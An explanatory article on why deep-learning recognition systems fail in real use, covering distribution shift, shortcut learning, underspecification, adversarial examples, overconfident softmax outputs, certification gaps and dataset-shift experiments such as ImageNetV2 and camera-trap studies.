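# How deep learning fails in cars, security cameras, hospitals and voice assistants

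## From tables and rules to images, sound and text

Deep learning is a way of building software from examples instead of rules written by people. Engineers fit a neural network, a long series of simple calculations arranged in layers, to a large collection of data. Since about 2010 the method has made computers much better at recognising objects in pictures, words in recorded speech and meaning in ordinary text, and companies have built it into cars, security cameras, hospital software and voice assistants. It also fails there, sometimes in ways that surprise the people who built or bought the system. Many of the causes lie in the kind of data it works on.

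A lot of older software works on tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns whose meaning someone fixed in advance, such as age, dose or account balance. Images, audio and free text are unstructured data because they have no fields with fixed meanings.

A drug-dose alert in a hospital's prescribing system is an example of rule-based software, meaning a program that follows conditions people wrote. The database has fields for the drug, the dose and the patient's weight. A pharmacist and a programmer can write the condition in a sentence: if the dose divided by the weight exceeds the limit listed for this drug, show a warning. The alert may be wrong because a nurse entered pounds instead of kilograms, or because the listed limit is out of date. But an investigator can find the bad entry or condition, correct it, and work out which earlier prescriptions it affected.

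Finding a pedestrian in a camera image is a different sort of problem. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for recognition networks, holds a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. None of these numbers is a field for "person". If the pedestrian steps left or a cloud covers the sun, thousands of them change while the correct answer stays the same. Images of different things can also have nearly the same pixel values. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of deep learning for *Nature*, gave the example of the Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and places may have very little in common pixel by pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against similar backgrounds may be nearly identical. A useful program has to ignore the large differences and respond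 to the small ones, and programmers have no practical way to write that as a list of conditions on pixel values.

### How a network is trained

A single unit of a network, called a neuron, does very little. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, wrote the total input to a neuron with three connections as

x = w₁f(z₁) + w₂f(z₂) + w₃f(z₃)

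Here f(z₁), f(z₂) and f(z₃) are the outputs of three neurons in the layer below, and the w's are weights, the adjustable numbers that set how much each output counts. The neuron then passes f(x) to the layer above. A popular choice for f leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. With enough of these neurons in enough layers, the network computes a probability for each possible label, given the image. The network that Krizhevsky and his co-authors built had 60 million adjustable numbers.

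Training sets the network's weights. It uses a training set, which in the simplest case is a collection of images, each with the correct label. The weights start as small random numbers, so the network's first answers are useless. For each answer, the training program calculates a loss, a number that grows with the size of the mistake. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, used the standard loss for this kind of task, which reduces to −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. If the network gives "person" a probability of 0.2 for an image of a person, the loss is 1.61, and at a probability of 0.9 it would be 0.11.

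The program then works out, for each weight separately, whether the cost would rise or fall if that weight went up by a tiny amount, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the cost:

new weight = old weight − ε × (∂cost/∂weight)

where ε is a small step size. It does this for a few images at a time, over and over, until the average cost stops falling. LeCun and colleagues compared the weights to knobs, and a typical system has hundreds of millions of them.

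Nobody describes a person to the network. In a trained image network, the first layer typically responds to edges at particular angles, the next to small arrangements of edges, and later ones to parts of familiar objects and then to whole objects. The training procedure finds these intermediate patterns, called features, on its own. This saves engineers a lot of work, but it also means the program has no line reading "if this is a pedestrian" that they could inspect after an accident, as a hospital can inspect its dose limits.

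### What a test score measures

A network with millions of weights can do well on its training images by fitting accidental regularities in them, as Hinton and colleagues warned. Engineers therefore hold back a second set of images, the test set, which is not used in training, and report the error rate on that. A network that has only memorised its training images will have a high error rate on the test set.

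This protection is limited because the test examples usually come from the same place as the training examples. Benchmark organisers even try to keep the two alike. In 2014 the organisers of the best-known image recognition contest added 60,658 photographs to the training set for one of its tasks, collected by the same procedure as some of the test images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), their account of the contest, says this was done to bring the training and testing data closer together. This makes the comparison between entrants fair, but a good score then measures performance only on data of the same kind. An error rate measured on daytime photographs from one city is a fair estimate for other daytime photographs from that city, but not for the same streets in snow. A system that learns an accidental pattern shared by both sets will score higher on both.

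A learned controller flew a racing drone around a course half a second faster than the Swiss champion, according to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. After someone changed the track slightly, human champions easily beat the controller, because it had been trained for only the original course. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system is trained on and the data it encounters in use.

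### From hand-designed to learned features

Programs processed images and speech, not just tables, for decades before deep learning took over, and some of them also learned from data. For those programs, an engineer who knew the field wrote a procedure that turned raw pixels or sound waves into a short list of measurements, called features. A fairly simple learning program then sorted the lists into categories.

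The results of the image contest show this change. Programs had to sort images from a subset of ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs, into 1,000 categories. The winners in 2010 and 2011 relied on hand-designed measurements of small patches of the image. The 2012 winner, a network by Krizhevsky and colleagues later known as AlexNet, worked directly on the colour values. The runner-up that year still used the older approach. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts the winning error rate at 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the task. A trained human has an error rate of about 5%, which is why some writers call the later networks "superhuman".

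The percentages are "top-5" errors, meaning that a program may name five objects for each image, and its answer counts as correct if any of them matches the label. The organisers allowed five guesses because they could label only one object per photograph, so a picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple. They also tried a measure that penalised a program less for confusing two breeds of dog than for mistaking a dog for a container ship. It ranked the entrants in the same order, and they dropped it. A ranking is enough for a contest, but a braking system cannot act on five guesses, and its maker needs to know which things the network confuses with which.

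Speech recognition changed slightly earlier. Older recognisers ran the sound wave through what Hinton and colleagues called "highly engineered" processing, designed to discard whatever experts thought irrelevant. Neural networks began to beat them on a small-vocabulary test in 2009, and by 2012 some were running on Android phones. On Switchboard, a standard test made of telephone conversations, a deep network cut the word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken) from 27.4% to 18.5%. A combination of older systems needed nearly seven times as much training data to match that.

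The same article contains good evidence of how narrow the older systems were. IBM's hand-engineered recogniser had a word error rate of 18.8% on broadcast news, where professionals speak clearly into good microphones. Google's had a word error rate of 52.3% on YouTube videos. The comparison is rough because the systems and their training data differed, but those differences alone probably don't explain so large a gap. The first deep networks lowered the error rates to 17.5% on broadcast news and about 47.6% on YouTube, so most of the gap remained. Learned features were better in both settings, but recording conditions still mattered far more than the choice of method.

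Text came next. Large language models, networks trained on very large amounts of writing, now produce translations, summaries and conversation. Most recently, vision-language models have combined the two lines of work. They take images and text together and answer in text or actions. The National Academies give the example of a household robot that puts things away according to preferences its owner describes in ordinary words. Such a robot faces the difficulties of both recognizing images and interpreting sentences.

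### False positives and false negatives

A recognition system can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a report of something that is not there, such as a pedestrian on an empty road. A false negative is a failure to report something that is there. Engineers usually track these errors with precision, the share of the system's reports that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that the system reports.

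A system that raises fewer false alarms tends to miss more real objects, because the network gives each possible detection a confidence score and someone has to decide how high the score must be before the system reacts. If a stretch of video contains 100 pedestrians, a system with a strict threshold might make 80 reports, of which 76 are right. Its precision is 95%, but it misses 24 people. With a looser threshold, the same network might make 150 reports, of which 96 are right. It misses only 4 people but raises 54 false alarms.

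Which setting is better depends on how much harm each mistake does. When the builders of ImageNet designed questions for their human labellers, they decided that a false positive would only mean extra labelling, while a false negative would damage the data. They therefore asked broad questions, such as "is there an animal in the image?", so that labellers would be unlikely to miss anything. The choice is harder elsewhere. A car that misses a pedestrian may kill her, but a car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind. A scan reader can miss a tumour or send a healthy patient for a biopsy. A false positive from a camera that searches a crowd for a wanted face may lead the police to stop an innocent person. A voice assistant that mishears its wake word opens a microphone when nobody has spoken to it.

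Benchmarks tend to hide the choice of threshold. The object detection task in the ImageNet contest averaged precision over all thresholds to give each program a single score. But a product has to run at one threshold, and a buyer who has seen only the average does not know how many errors of either kind to expect.

### When the output acts on the world

A wrong database entry does no harm until somebody uses it, and in many offices a clerk or customer will notice the error first. The output of a recognition system often has much more direct consequences. It may turn a steering wheel, send a patrol to an address or change a diagnosis. The National Academies describe a factory robot that mistakes a worker for an object it should move.

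In *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Arnold and Toner (2021) listed conditions that make such errors more likely or more severe. One is speed, since a system may act before a person can intervene. Another is running the same recognition network in every car in a fleet, because every car then has the same flaws. They also noted that people who work beside a system that is nearly always right tend to stop watching it.

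Rule-based software has also been able to injure people for as long as it has controlled machines. Arnold and Toner cited the Boeing 737 MAX, which does not use machine learning and whose two crashes killed hundreds. They distinguished deep learning from many older automated systems, for which engineers could test every case beforehand or prove mathematically that the behaviour would stay within bounds. The number of possible 224 by 224 colour images, at 256 levels for each value, has more than 362,000 digits, so engineers can check only a sample. A sample shows how the system behaves on average but reveals little about rare cases.

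Arnold and Toner sorted accidents into three classes, using a scheme that researchers at the AI company DeepMind had developed. They invented their examples but based most of them on real events.

Failures of robustness occur when a system malfunctions because it receives abnormal or unexpected input. In one example, driverless taxis that have learned to brake for human faces begin stopping short near city buses that carry an advertisement with a singer's portrait. Failures of specification occur when the system pursues a goal slightly different from the one its designers had in mind. In another example, a navigation app designed to find empty roads does so by sending drivers into a neighbourhood that is empty because of an approaching wildfire. Failures of assurance occur when people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. In a third example, an ambulance dispatch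 program suddenly sends patients from all over New York to a few hospitals in Queens. The human dispatchers notice but do nothing, because the program's odd decisions have worked out well before.

The classes can overlap in a single accident. In another scenario, a ship's vision system fails to warn of debris in fog, which looks like a robustness failure, but the ship hits the debris because the crew has stopped routinely posting a lookout. The distinction still helps in deciding what to repair. More varied training images might help the taxis but would not help the navigation app or the dispatchers.

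## Why learned recognition fails differently from written rules

Researchers have described at least five ways a recognition system can fail. The data may change after training, the network may rely on the wrong cue, or training may leave its behaviour in new conditions to chance. Many tiny changes to an input may add up to a large one, and the network may have to choose from a list that lacks the right answer. Several of these can contribute to one accident, but they call for different tests and remedies.

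### Distribution shift

Write x for an input, such as a camera image, and y for its correct label. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of the two, and a test score is an estimate of an average over it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, wrote the expected loss of a trained model f as

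R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

Here ℓ is the loss on one example, P is the distribution behind the training data, and E is the average. After a shift, the data comes from a different distribution P′, and a low R(f) guarantees nothing about the average loss on P′.

There are two ways to split the joint distribution into factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

The term p(y | x) is the probability of a label given the image, and p(x | y) is the probability of an image given the label. We can use these terms to distinguish three kinds of shift.

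The distribution of inputs, p(x), can change while the probability of each label given the input, p(y | x), stays the same. Cummings (2021) gave the example of lane markings partly covered by snow in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*. The markings still mean the same thing, but they no longer look like those in the training images.

When class frequencies change, p(y), how common each class is, changes, but p(x | y), how each class looks, stays the same. Suppose a network that reads scans flags 90% of patients who have a disease and 10% of those who do not. If half the patients in the test set are ill, 90% of its flags are right. A clinic then uses the same network for screening, where the disease looks the same but only 10 patients in 1,000 have it. The network flags 9 of those 10 and 99 of the 990 healthy patients, so only 9 of its 108 flags,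 or about 8%, are right.

When the meaning of a label changes, p(y | x) changes. A network might label traffic lanes as open or closed to private cars. If the city opens its bus lanes to everyone, the correct label for the same image changes, and every old training example of a bus lane is now mislabeled.

An engineer can often deal with changed frequencies by adjusting the threshold, but changed inputs usually require new images and changed meanings require new labels. These changes can also be hard to notice. One check, described in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), is to train a second classifier to tell old data from new. If it succeeds, the two sets differ. This check would miss the bus lanes if run on images alone, because the pictures haven't changed.

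### Shortcut learning

A network can also learn the wrong thing from data that looks adequate. Geirhos and colleagues defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. As an example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures arranged the same way, but it did no better than random guessing when the shapes were in other positions, because it had learned location instead of shape.

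At least three rules fitted the training pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the data marks shape as the intended cue, though a person would assume it is. The usual loss doesn't favour shape either, because it falls whenever any cue helps to predict the label. Once a simple cue has raised the probability of the correct label to 0.99, the loss is only 0.01, so learning anything else can reduce it very little.

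Real data contains many cues that accompany the right answer without determining it. Cows usually stand on grass, so a network may fail to recognise a cow on a beach. One pneumonia detector identified which hospital an X-ray came from, partly by a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there. BERT, a widely used language model, did better than chance at picking the correct line of an argument by detecting words such as "not".

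Some shortcuts are the best possible strategy on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues discussed a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The doctors may have known things about the patient that the photograph did not show, so a classifier that did not use the marks could have scored worse on the test set. In use, however, the classifier might be given photographs taken before any doctor has marked the skin.

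Collecting more data does not help if the new examples contain the same cue. Engineers can block a shortcut, but only if they think of it first. For example, a convolutional network could not have used position in the star and moon task, because it applies the same small filters across the whole image.

### Underspecification

Two models can have the same test score and still behave very differently outside the test. D'Amour and colleagues called a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many such models and test results can't be used to choose between them.

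One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic with only two unknown numbers. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate β per day and remain infectious for D days on average. At the start, when almost everybody can still catch it, the number of infected people grows at the rate

growth rate = β − 1/D

Early case counts determine the growth rate, β − 1/D, but not β and D separately. The growth rate is 0.3 per day both when β = 0.5 and D = 5 (0.5 − 0.2) and when β = 0.4 and D = 10 (0.4 − 0.1). Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that about 23% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second predicts about 40%. Which version the fitting program returns depends on its starting value of D.

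A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers, and many different settings of them can score about equally well on one test but differ on another. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, on the same ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on the ordinary test set and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs. A copy's ordinary score did little to predict how well it would do on the pixelated versions. On average, any two copies gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary test images and 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied positions and settings.

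The researchers found similar variation in networks meant for real use. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease differed more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test, although there were only 287 such images. The researchers also measured how strongly copies of the language model BERT linked professions with men or women. The correlation between these links and US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the seed.

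These identically trained networks had different defects, so a mismatch between training data and the world can't be the only problem. A company that retrains its network for a software update therefore can't assume the new version will behave like the old one in conditions the test set leaves out, even if both versions get the same test score.

### Sensitivity to small coordinated changes

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues altered photographs so slightly that people could hardly see the difference, yet AlexNet labelled all of them as ostriches. They called such inputs adversarial examples. Random noise does much less damage. When noise made handwritten digits hardly readable, a network still identified about half of them correctly, but calculated changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

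Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation. Consider a linear model, which multiplies every input by a weight and adds the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An attacker may move each input by at most a small amount ε. She raises the inputs that have positive weights and lowers those that have negative ones, so every change pushes the score upwards. If the average size of a weight is m, the total change is

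change in score = ε × m × n

For a 224 by 224 colour image, n = 150,528. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record is 1/255. With weights of average size 0.01, the change is

(1/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 5.9

If the model converts its score to a probability with the usual logistic formula, 1/(1 + e^−score), this change in the score is enough to move an answer from 5% to 95%. If the attacker had chosen the direction of each step at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by only about 0.015.

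Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave in a nearly linear way because engineers choose components that are easy to train. Their attack uses the same kind of calculation as training. It works out how the loss depends on each pixel, instead of each weight, and moves every pixel one small step in the direction that makes the loss larger:

altered image = image + ε × sign(∂loss/∂image)

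A neural network misclassified 89.4% of images of handwritten digits that had been altered visibly, but not enough to make the digits hard to read. Its average confidence in these wrong answers was 97.6%.

Later measurements cast doubt on the linear explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its altered copy generally lie in different linear regions of a network, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The arithmetic still holds for linear models, but it is probably only part of the explanation for deep networks.

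Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave a rival account. They argued that images contain patterns that really do predict the label but are too faint or too strange for people to notice. With labels y written as +1 or −1, they called a feature f useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

The feature is robust if it stays useful after an attacker has made the worst small change δ that the rules allow:

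E[minimum over δ of y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Training reinforces any feature that improves a network's predictions, so networks learn fragile features along with robust ones. An attacker only has to reverse the fragile ones to cause an error.

To test this, the researchers took images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They altered each one slightly until a network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it as that class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", so the whole collection looked mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It got 63.3% right when they had picked the false classes at random, and 43.7% when each class always received the same false label. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. The invisible changes must therefore have contained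 real information about the classes.

This does not prove that every adversarial example works in the same way, and Ilyas and colleagues left room for other causes. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to separate attacks that use features of the data from those that exploit a blind spot in one network. They made adversarial examples for one network and tested them on four others that differed only in their random seeds. If the others also changed their answers, the attack had probably used features of the data; otherwise, it had found a blind spot in the first network. A sizeable share of the weakest attacks exploited blind spots, while stronger ones mostly used shared features. When the researchers built examples to fool only one network, flipping, cropping or slightly rotating them restored the right answer about 86% of the time.

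Replacing a network may remove blind spots specific to it, but an attack on features that other networks share can work on systems the attacker has never seen.

### Forced choice and false confidence

A classifier usually ends with a formula called softmax, which turns its raw scores z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities:

probability of class k = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

Softmax converts a network's scores into probabilities that always add up to one. Suppose a network can label objects only as cars, pedestrians or cyclists, and the camera captures a horse. If the scores are 4, 1 and 0, the network outputs "car" with a probability of 94%. Scores of −4, −7 and −8 would give the same result, because only the differences between them matter. Even if every score is very low, softmax divides all the probability among the three classes, and there is no "none of these" option unless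 engineers add one.

Many detection systems have a background class for regions without an object of interest. These systems don't have to label a horse as one of the road users they know, but they may classify it as background and miss it.

A network's confidence can also be wrong. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks whose neurons replace negative totals with zero. Such a network consists of many linear pieces. If we multiply an input by a larger and larger number t, it eventually stays on one piece, where the gap between the two highest scores normally grows in proportion to t. The network therefore becomes most confident far from its training data. With two classes, a gap of 2 means a confidence of 88%, and a gap of 10 means more than 99.99%.

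For images, confidence cannot grow without limit because pixel values have a maximum, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out. There are also partial remedies. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence far from the training data, with little effect on their ordinary accuracy. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a specially designed extra class stops confidence in the original classes from growing without limit, and that for this type of network the extra class eventually dominates. But a guarantee about very distant inputs may not help with a picture of a horse on a road, which has ordinary brightness and mostly ordinary scenery and so is not far from the training data in this mathematical sense.

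### Testing without a complete specification

Engineers normally test software against a specification, a written statement of what it must do for every permitted input. They can write one for a dose alert, but a specification for pedestrian detection would have to define every image that contains a pedestrian, including people who are bending down, carrying a mattress or half hidden by a van. Geirhos and colleagues observed that for complex problems the intended solution is "mostly impossible to formalise", which is why engineers use examples instead and why deep learning is most attractive for the tasks that are hardest to specify.

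*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) describes a car whose controller uses the distance to the vehicle ahead to calculate how hard to brake. If the distance is correct, or its error has a known limit, engineers can prove that the car stays within safe bounds. But a neural network that estimates distance from camera images has no known error limit, and its errors depend on light and weather in complicated ways. Without a specification, engineers have no basis for unit tests, which check one component at a time, or for designing each part on the assumption that the others work.

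One substitute is a perception contract, which lists the range of network outputs that would keep the car safe for each true state of the car and its surroundings. Engineers can prove that the car is safe as long as the network stays within the contract, but they can only check whether it does on data, under conditions that experts thought to include. Miao and colleagues used the contract in reverse while the car was running. Their system worked out which true distances might have produced a doubtful reading and acted on the riskiest one. In simulation, this prevented 33 of 45 safety violations and made trips only 2.8% longer on average. In the other 12 cases, the contract they had estimated from data did not fully fit the network.

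Testers can also write down parts of a specification. D'Amour and colleagues described three kinds of "stress test" for checking a model against them. One compares results between groups, such as patients with different skin types. Another uses data that differs from the training data in a known way. The third changes one detail of an input and checks that the answer changes only when it should. These tests can show that a model fails to meet a particular expectation, but passing them all does not show that the list of expectations was complete.

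This makes certification difficult, because an inspector can't just match every requirement to a test. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner reviewed the standards for automated cars in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026). Two central standards, ISO 26262 on faults in electronic systems and ISO 21448 on hazards that arise without any fault, do not explicitly mention deep neural networks. Newer documents such as ISO PAS 8800 and UL 4600 address them, but the reviewers concluded that no standard covers all of their limitations. Cummings warned against filling the gap with demonstrations, because driving well on a sunny, well-marked road shows only that a car can handle easy conditions.

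### Are these failures new?

Each of the five mechanisms resembles failures in older kinds of software. Cummings defined brittleness as the inability of "any algorithm" to adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions, and her examples included conventional software. In her view, people wrongly assumed that the Boeing 737 MAX's control code needed no scrutiny as a new component because earlier 737s had flown for decades. She attributed long delays in the F-35 fighter programme partly to immature software testing. Written rules also fail on inputs their authors did not foresee, such as a blank weight field in a dose alert that divides by body weight.

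Shift also affects models of tabular data. The sepsis warning model from Epic, a maker of hospital record software, performed worse in outside hospitals than the company had reported. D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification even in simple linear models that predict eye pressure from lists of genetic variants. The 1,000 versions they built performed about equally well on British patients, but their results varied much more on other patients. A version's performance on one group was only weakly correlated with its performance on the other (0.135).

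Adversarial examples also fool models much simpler than deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical models, that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They considered it somewhat misguided to single out deep networks, which are at least capable of representing a function that resists such attacks. Ordinary training does not require them to learn such a function. Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues described laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze until the experimenters discovered that the rats were smelling the paint.

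The ways deep learning fails are therefore not new, but working on images, sound and text changes what people can do about the failures. A database can reject a body weight of 700 kilograms because someone has defined what the field means. A simple range check cannot reject a photograph of an overturned lorry, because all its pixel values are valid. The number of inputs also affects how far an attack can move the score. With ten inputs instead of 150,528, and the same weights and step size, the attack calculated above would move it by about 0.0004.

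Repairing a trained network is also less predictable than correcting a written rule such as a dose limit. Retraining may alter millions of weights at once, and the network's behaviour may change in situations nobody tested.

People are poor judges of which inputs a network will get wrong. Geirhos and colleagues noted that networks generalise to new images, but often in ways nobody intended. Some confidently label an abstract pattern as a guitar, yet a changed background or a little noise can make them miss an object that any person would recognise. A tester who chooses hard cases by intuition will include fog and darkness but may never think of abstract patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people did somewhat better. Given a choice of labels, they guessed the machine's wrong label more often than chance. But they had been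 told to think about the machine's answer, which a driver or nurse has little reason to do.

These differences are matters of degree. A model that uses thousands of database columns and millions of weights is also hard to inspect, and a camera that checks bottle caps under constant light may cause few problems.

### From possible failures to frequent ones

A proof or a laboratory example shows that a failure can happen. How often it happens also depends on how often the system meets the conditions that cause it:

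failure rate = sum over all situations of p(situation) × p(failure | situation)

Theory mostly concerns the second factor. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely finds, and they did not know how often such inputs occur. The proof about growing confidence involves inputs that a camera may never produce. Recognizing cows by the grass around them does no harm on a farm where the cows never leave the meadow.

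A rare situation can still matter in a large fleet. Suppose a network always fails in a situation that occurs once per million kilometres. A car that travels 50,000 kilometres a year would meet it about once in 20 years, and its owner might reasonably believe that the system works. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would meet it about 50 times a year. An engineer cannot determine from any of the five mechanisms whether the true figure is one per million kilometres or one per billion.

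## Dataset experiments: the same task under new conditions

Researchers can measure how often a network fails in a given situation by keeping the task fixed and changing the data. They run a trained network on two sets of test images that differ in a known way and compare the scores. The network's weights are the same both times, so any gap too large to be chance must come from the images or their labels.

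### New photographs of the same things

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second ImageNet test set, now known as ImageNetV2, by repeating the original organisers' steps as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from about the same years, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. They ran existing networks on 10,000 of the new photographs, counting only each network's first guess. The best network's accuracy fell from 82.9% on the original test set to 72.2% on the new one, and AlexNet's fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

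Chance could explain about one point of this. Another possible cause was overuse of the old test set. Engineers had tuned their networks on the same images for almost a decade, so the old scores might have been too flattering. In that case the newest networks, which came after the most tuning, should have lost the most. In fact they tended to lose slightly less. With both accuracies in percent, the results fitted the line

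new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

so each point gained on the old photographs was worth about 1.1 points on the new ones.

The remaining explanation was the photographs themselves. When the researchers used only the easiest of their new candidate images, the networks' scores returned almost exactly to their old level. A small difference in how people had picked the images had lowered the scores by about as much as five years of progress had raised them.

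Later networks recovered much of this loss, but people handled the change better. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues) compared networks with five people trained for the task. Only the newest networks, as of 2020, matched the best of the five. On the 590 object classes, human accuracy was still 4% higher than the best network's on the original images and 11% higher on the new ones.

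Other collections make bigger changes. ImageNet-C, one of the tests in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), applies 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur and simulated weather, to the 50,000 standard ImageNet test images. Each damaged image can be compared with its original, so if the network's answer changes, the damage is the cause.

ObjectNet's photographs vary in background, rotation and viewpoint, and about 18,500 of them show objects that belong to ImageNet classes. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, puts the drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ObjectNet at about 40 to 45 percentage points. Because all three conditions change at once, researchers can't tell from the total drop which one reduced accuracy most. Later networks do much better. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions from the internet and released in 2021, lost far less accuracy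 on ObjectNet than ImageNet-trained networks with the same ImageNet score.

Texture is harder to separate from the object. Before their work on shortcuts, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly answered "cat", while networks trained on ImageNet tended to answer "elephant". Training on repainted pictures, in which texture no longer predicted the label, made the networks rely more on shape.

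*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) points out that an average score can hide this kind of weakness. Suppose 95% of test images show objects with their usual texture and background, and a network gets 98% of those right but only 40% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is still 95%.

### Animals in unfamiliar places

Biologists count wild animals with camera traps, which take a picture when heat or movement triggers them. These cameras are also useful for experiments, because each one has nearly the same background in every picture and no photographer chooses the shot. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a network on pictures that ten of the cameras took on even days, then tested it on pictures from the same ten cameras on odd days and from nine other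 cameras.

The network was wrong on 19.06% of the animals at familiar locations and 41.04% at new ones, although the region and the general mix of species were the same. When the researchers cropped every picture to the animal, removing most of the background, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. The rate at new locations was still more than twice as high. Lighting, camera angle and the scenery left inside the crop may explain the remaining gap.

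Eight years later, *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) tested newer networks on the same collection, using images cropped by an automatic detector. The best network, a version of CLIP adapted to wildlife, had an error rate of 8.3% at familiar locations and 15.5% at new ones. The comparison is rough because the two teams selected their images differently, but it suggests that accuracy at familiar locations has barely changed since 2018, while the error rate at new ones has fallen by about a fifth.

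Some of the remaining gap may exist because the pictures from the new locations were probably somewhat harder to begin with. Santamaria and his co-authors also tested the original CLIP, which had no extra training on camera traps, so all the locations were equally new to it. It got 39.14% right at the "familiar" locations and 34.67% at the "new" ones.

Losses between continents are much larger. CLIP with a small trainable add-on reached 84.77% accuracy on African photographs after training on others from the same project, but only 16.17% on American ones. The drop reflects a change in species as well as scenery. But the original CLIP scored 34.67% on the same American photographs, so training on African photographs had cut its accuracy on American ones by more than half. The team's own system, which adds written descriptions of the animals, reached 90.74% in Africa and 39.96% in America.

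*Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) proposed a practical way around the problem. A general detector finds animals at any location, and biologists label a small number of local images to train a classifier that names the species. This works for surveys where someone has time to label images first.

### Accuracy on the line

The straight line that Recht and his co-authors found also appears in many other experiments. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on changed data against its accuracy on data like its training data. After they stretched both scales near 0% and 100%, the points often fell close to a line. The table gives R², which is 1 when all the points lie exactly on the line.

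| Change in the test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Small photographs, with artificial fog added | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, from 2002–2013 to 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Animal photographs from new cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Animal photographs from new cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite and animal photographs come from WILDS, a collection of datasets in which the change in conditions arose in real use rather than being made with an image editor. For the satellite images, the researchers scored each model on the region of the world where it did worst.

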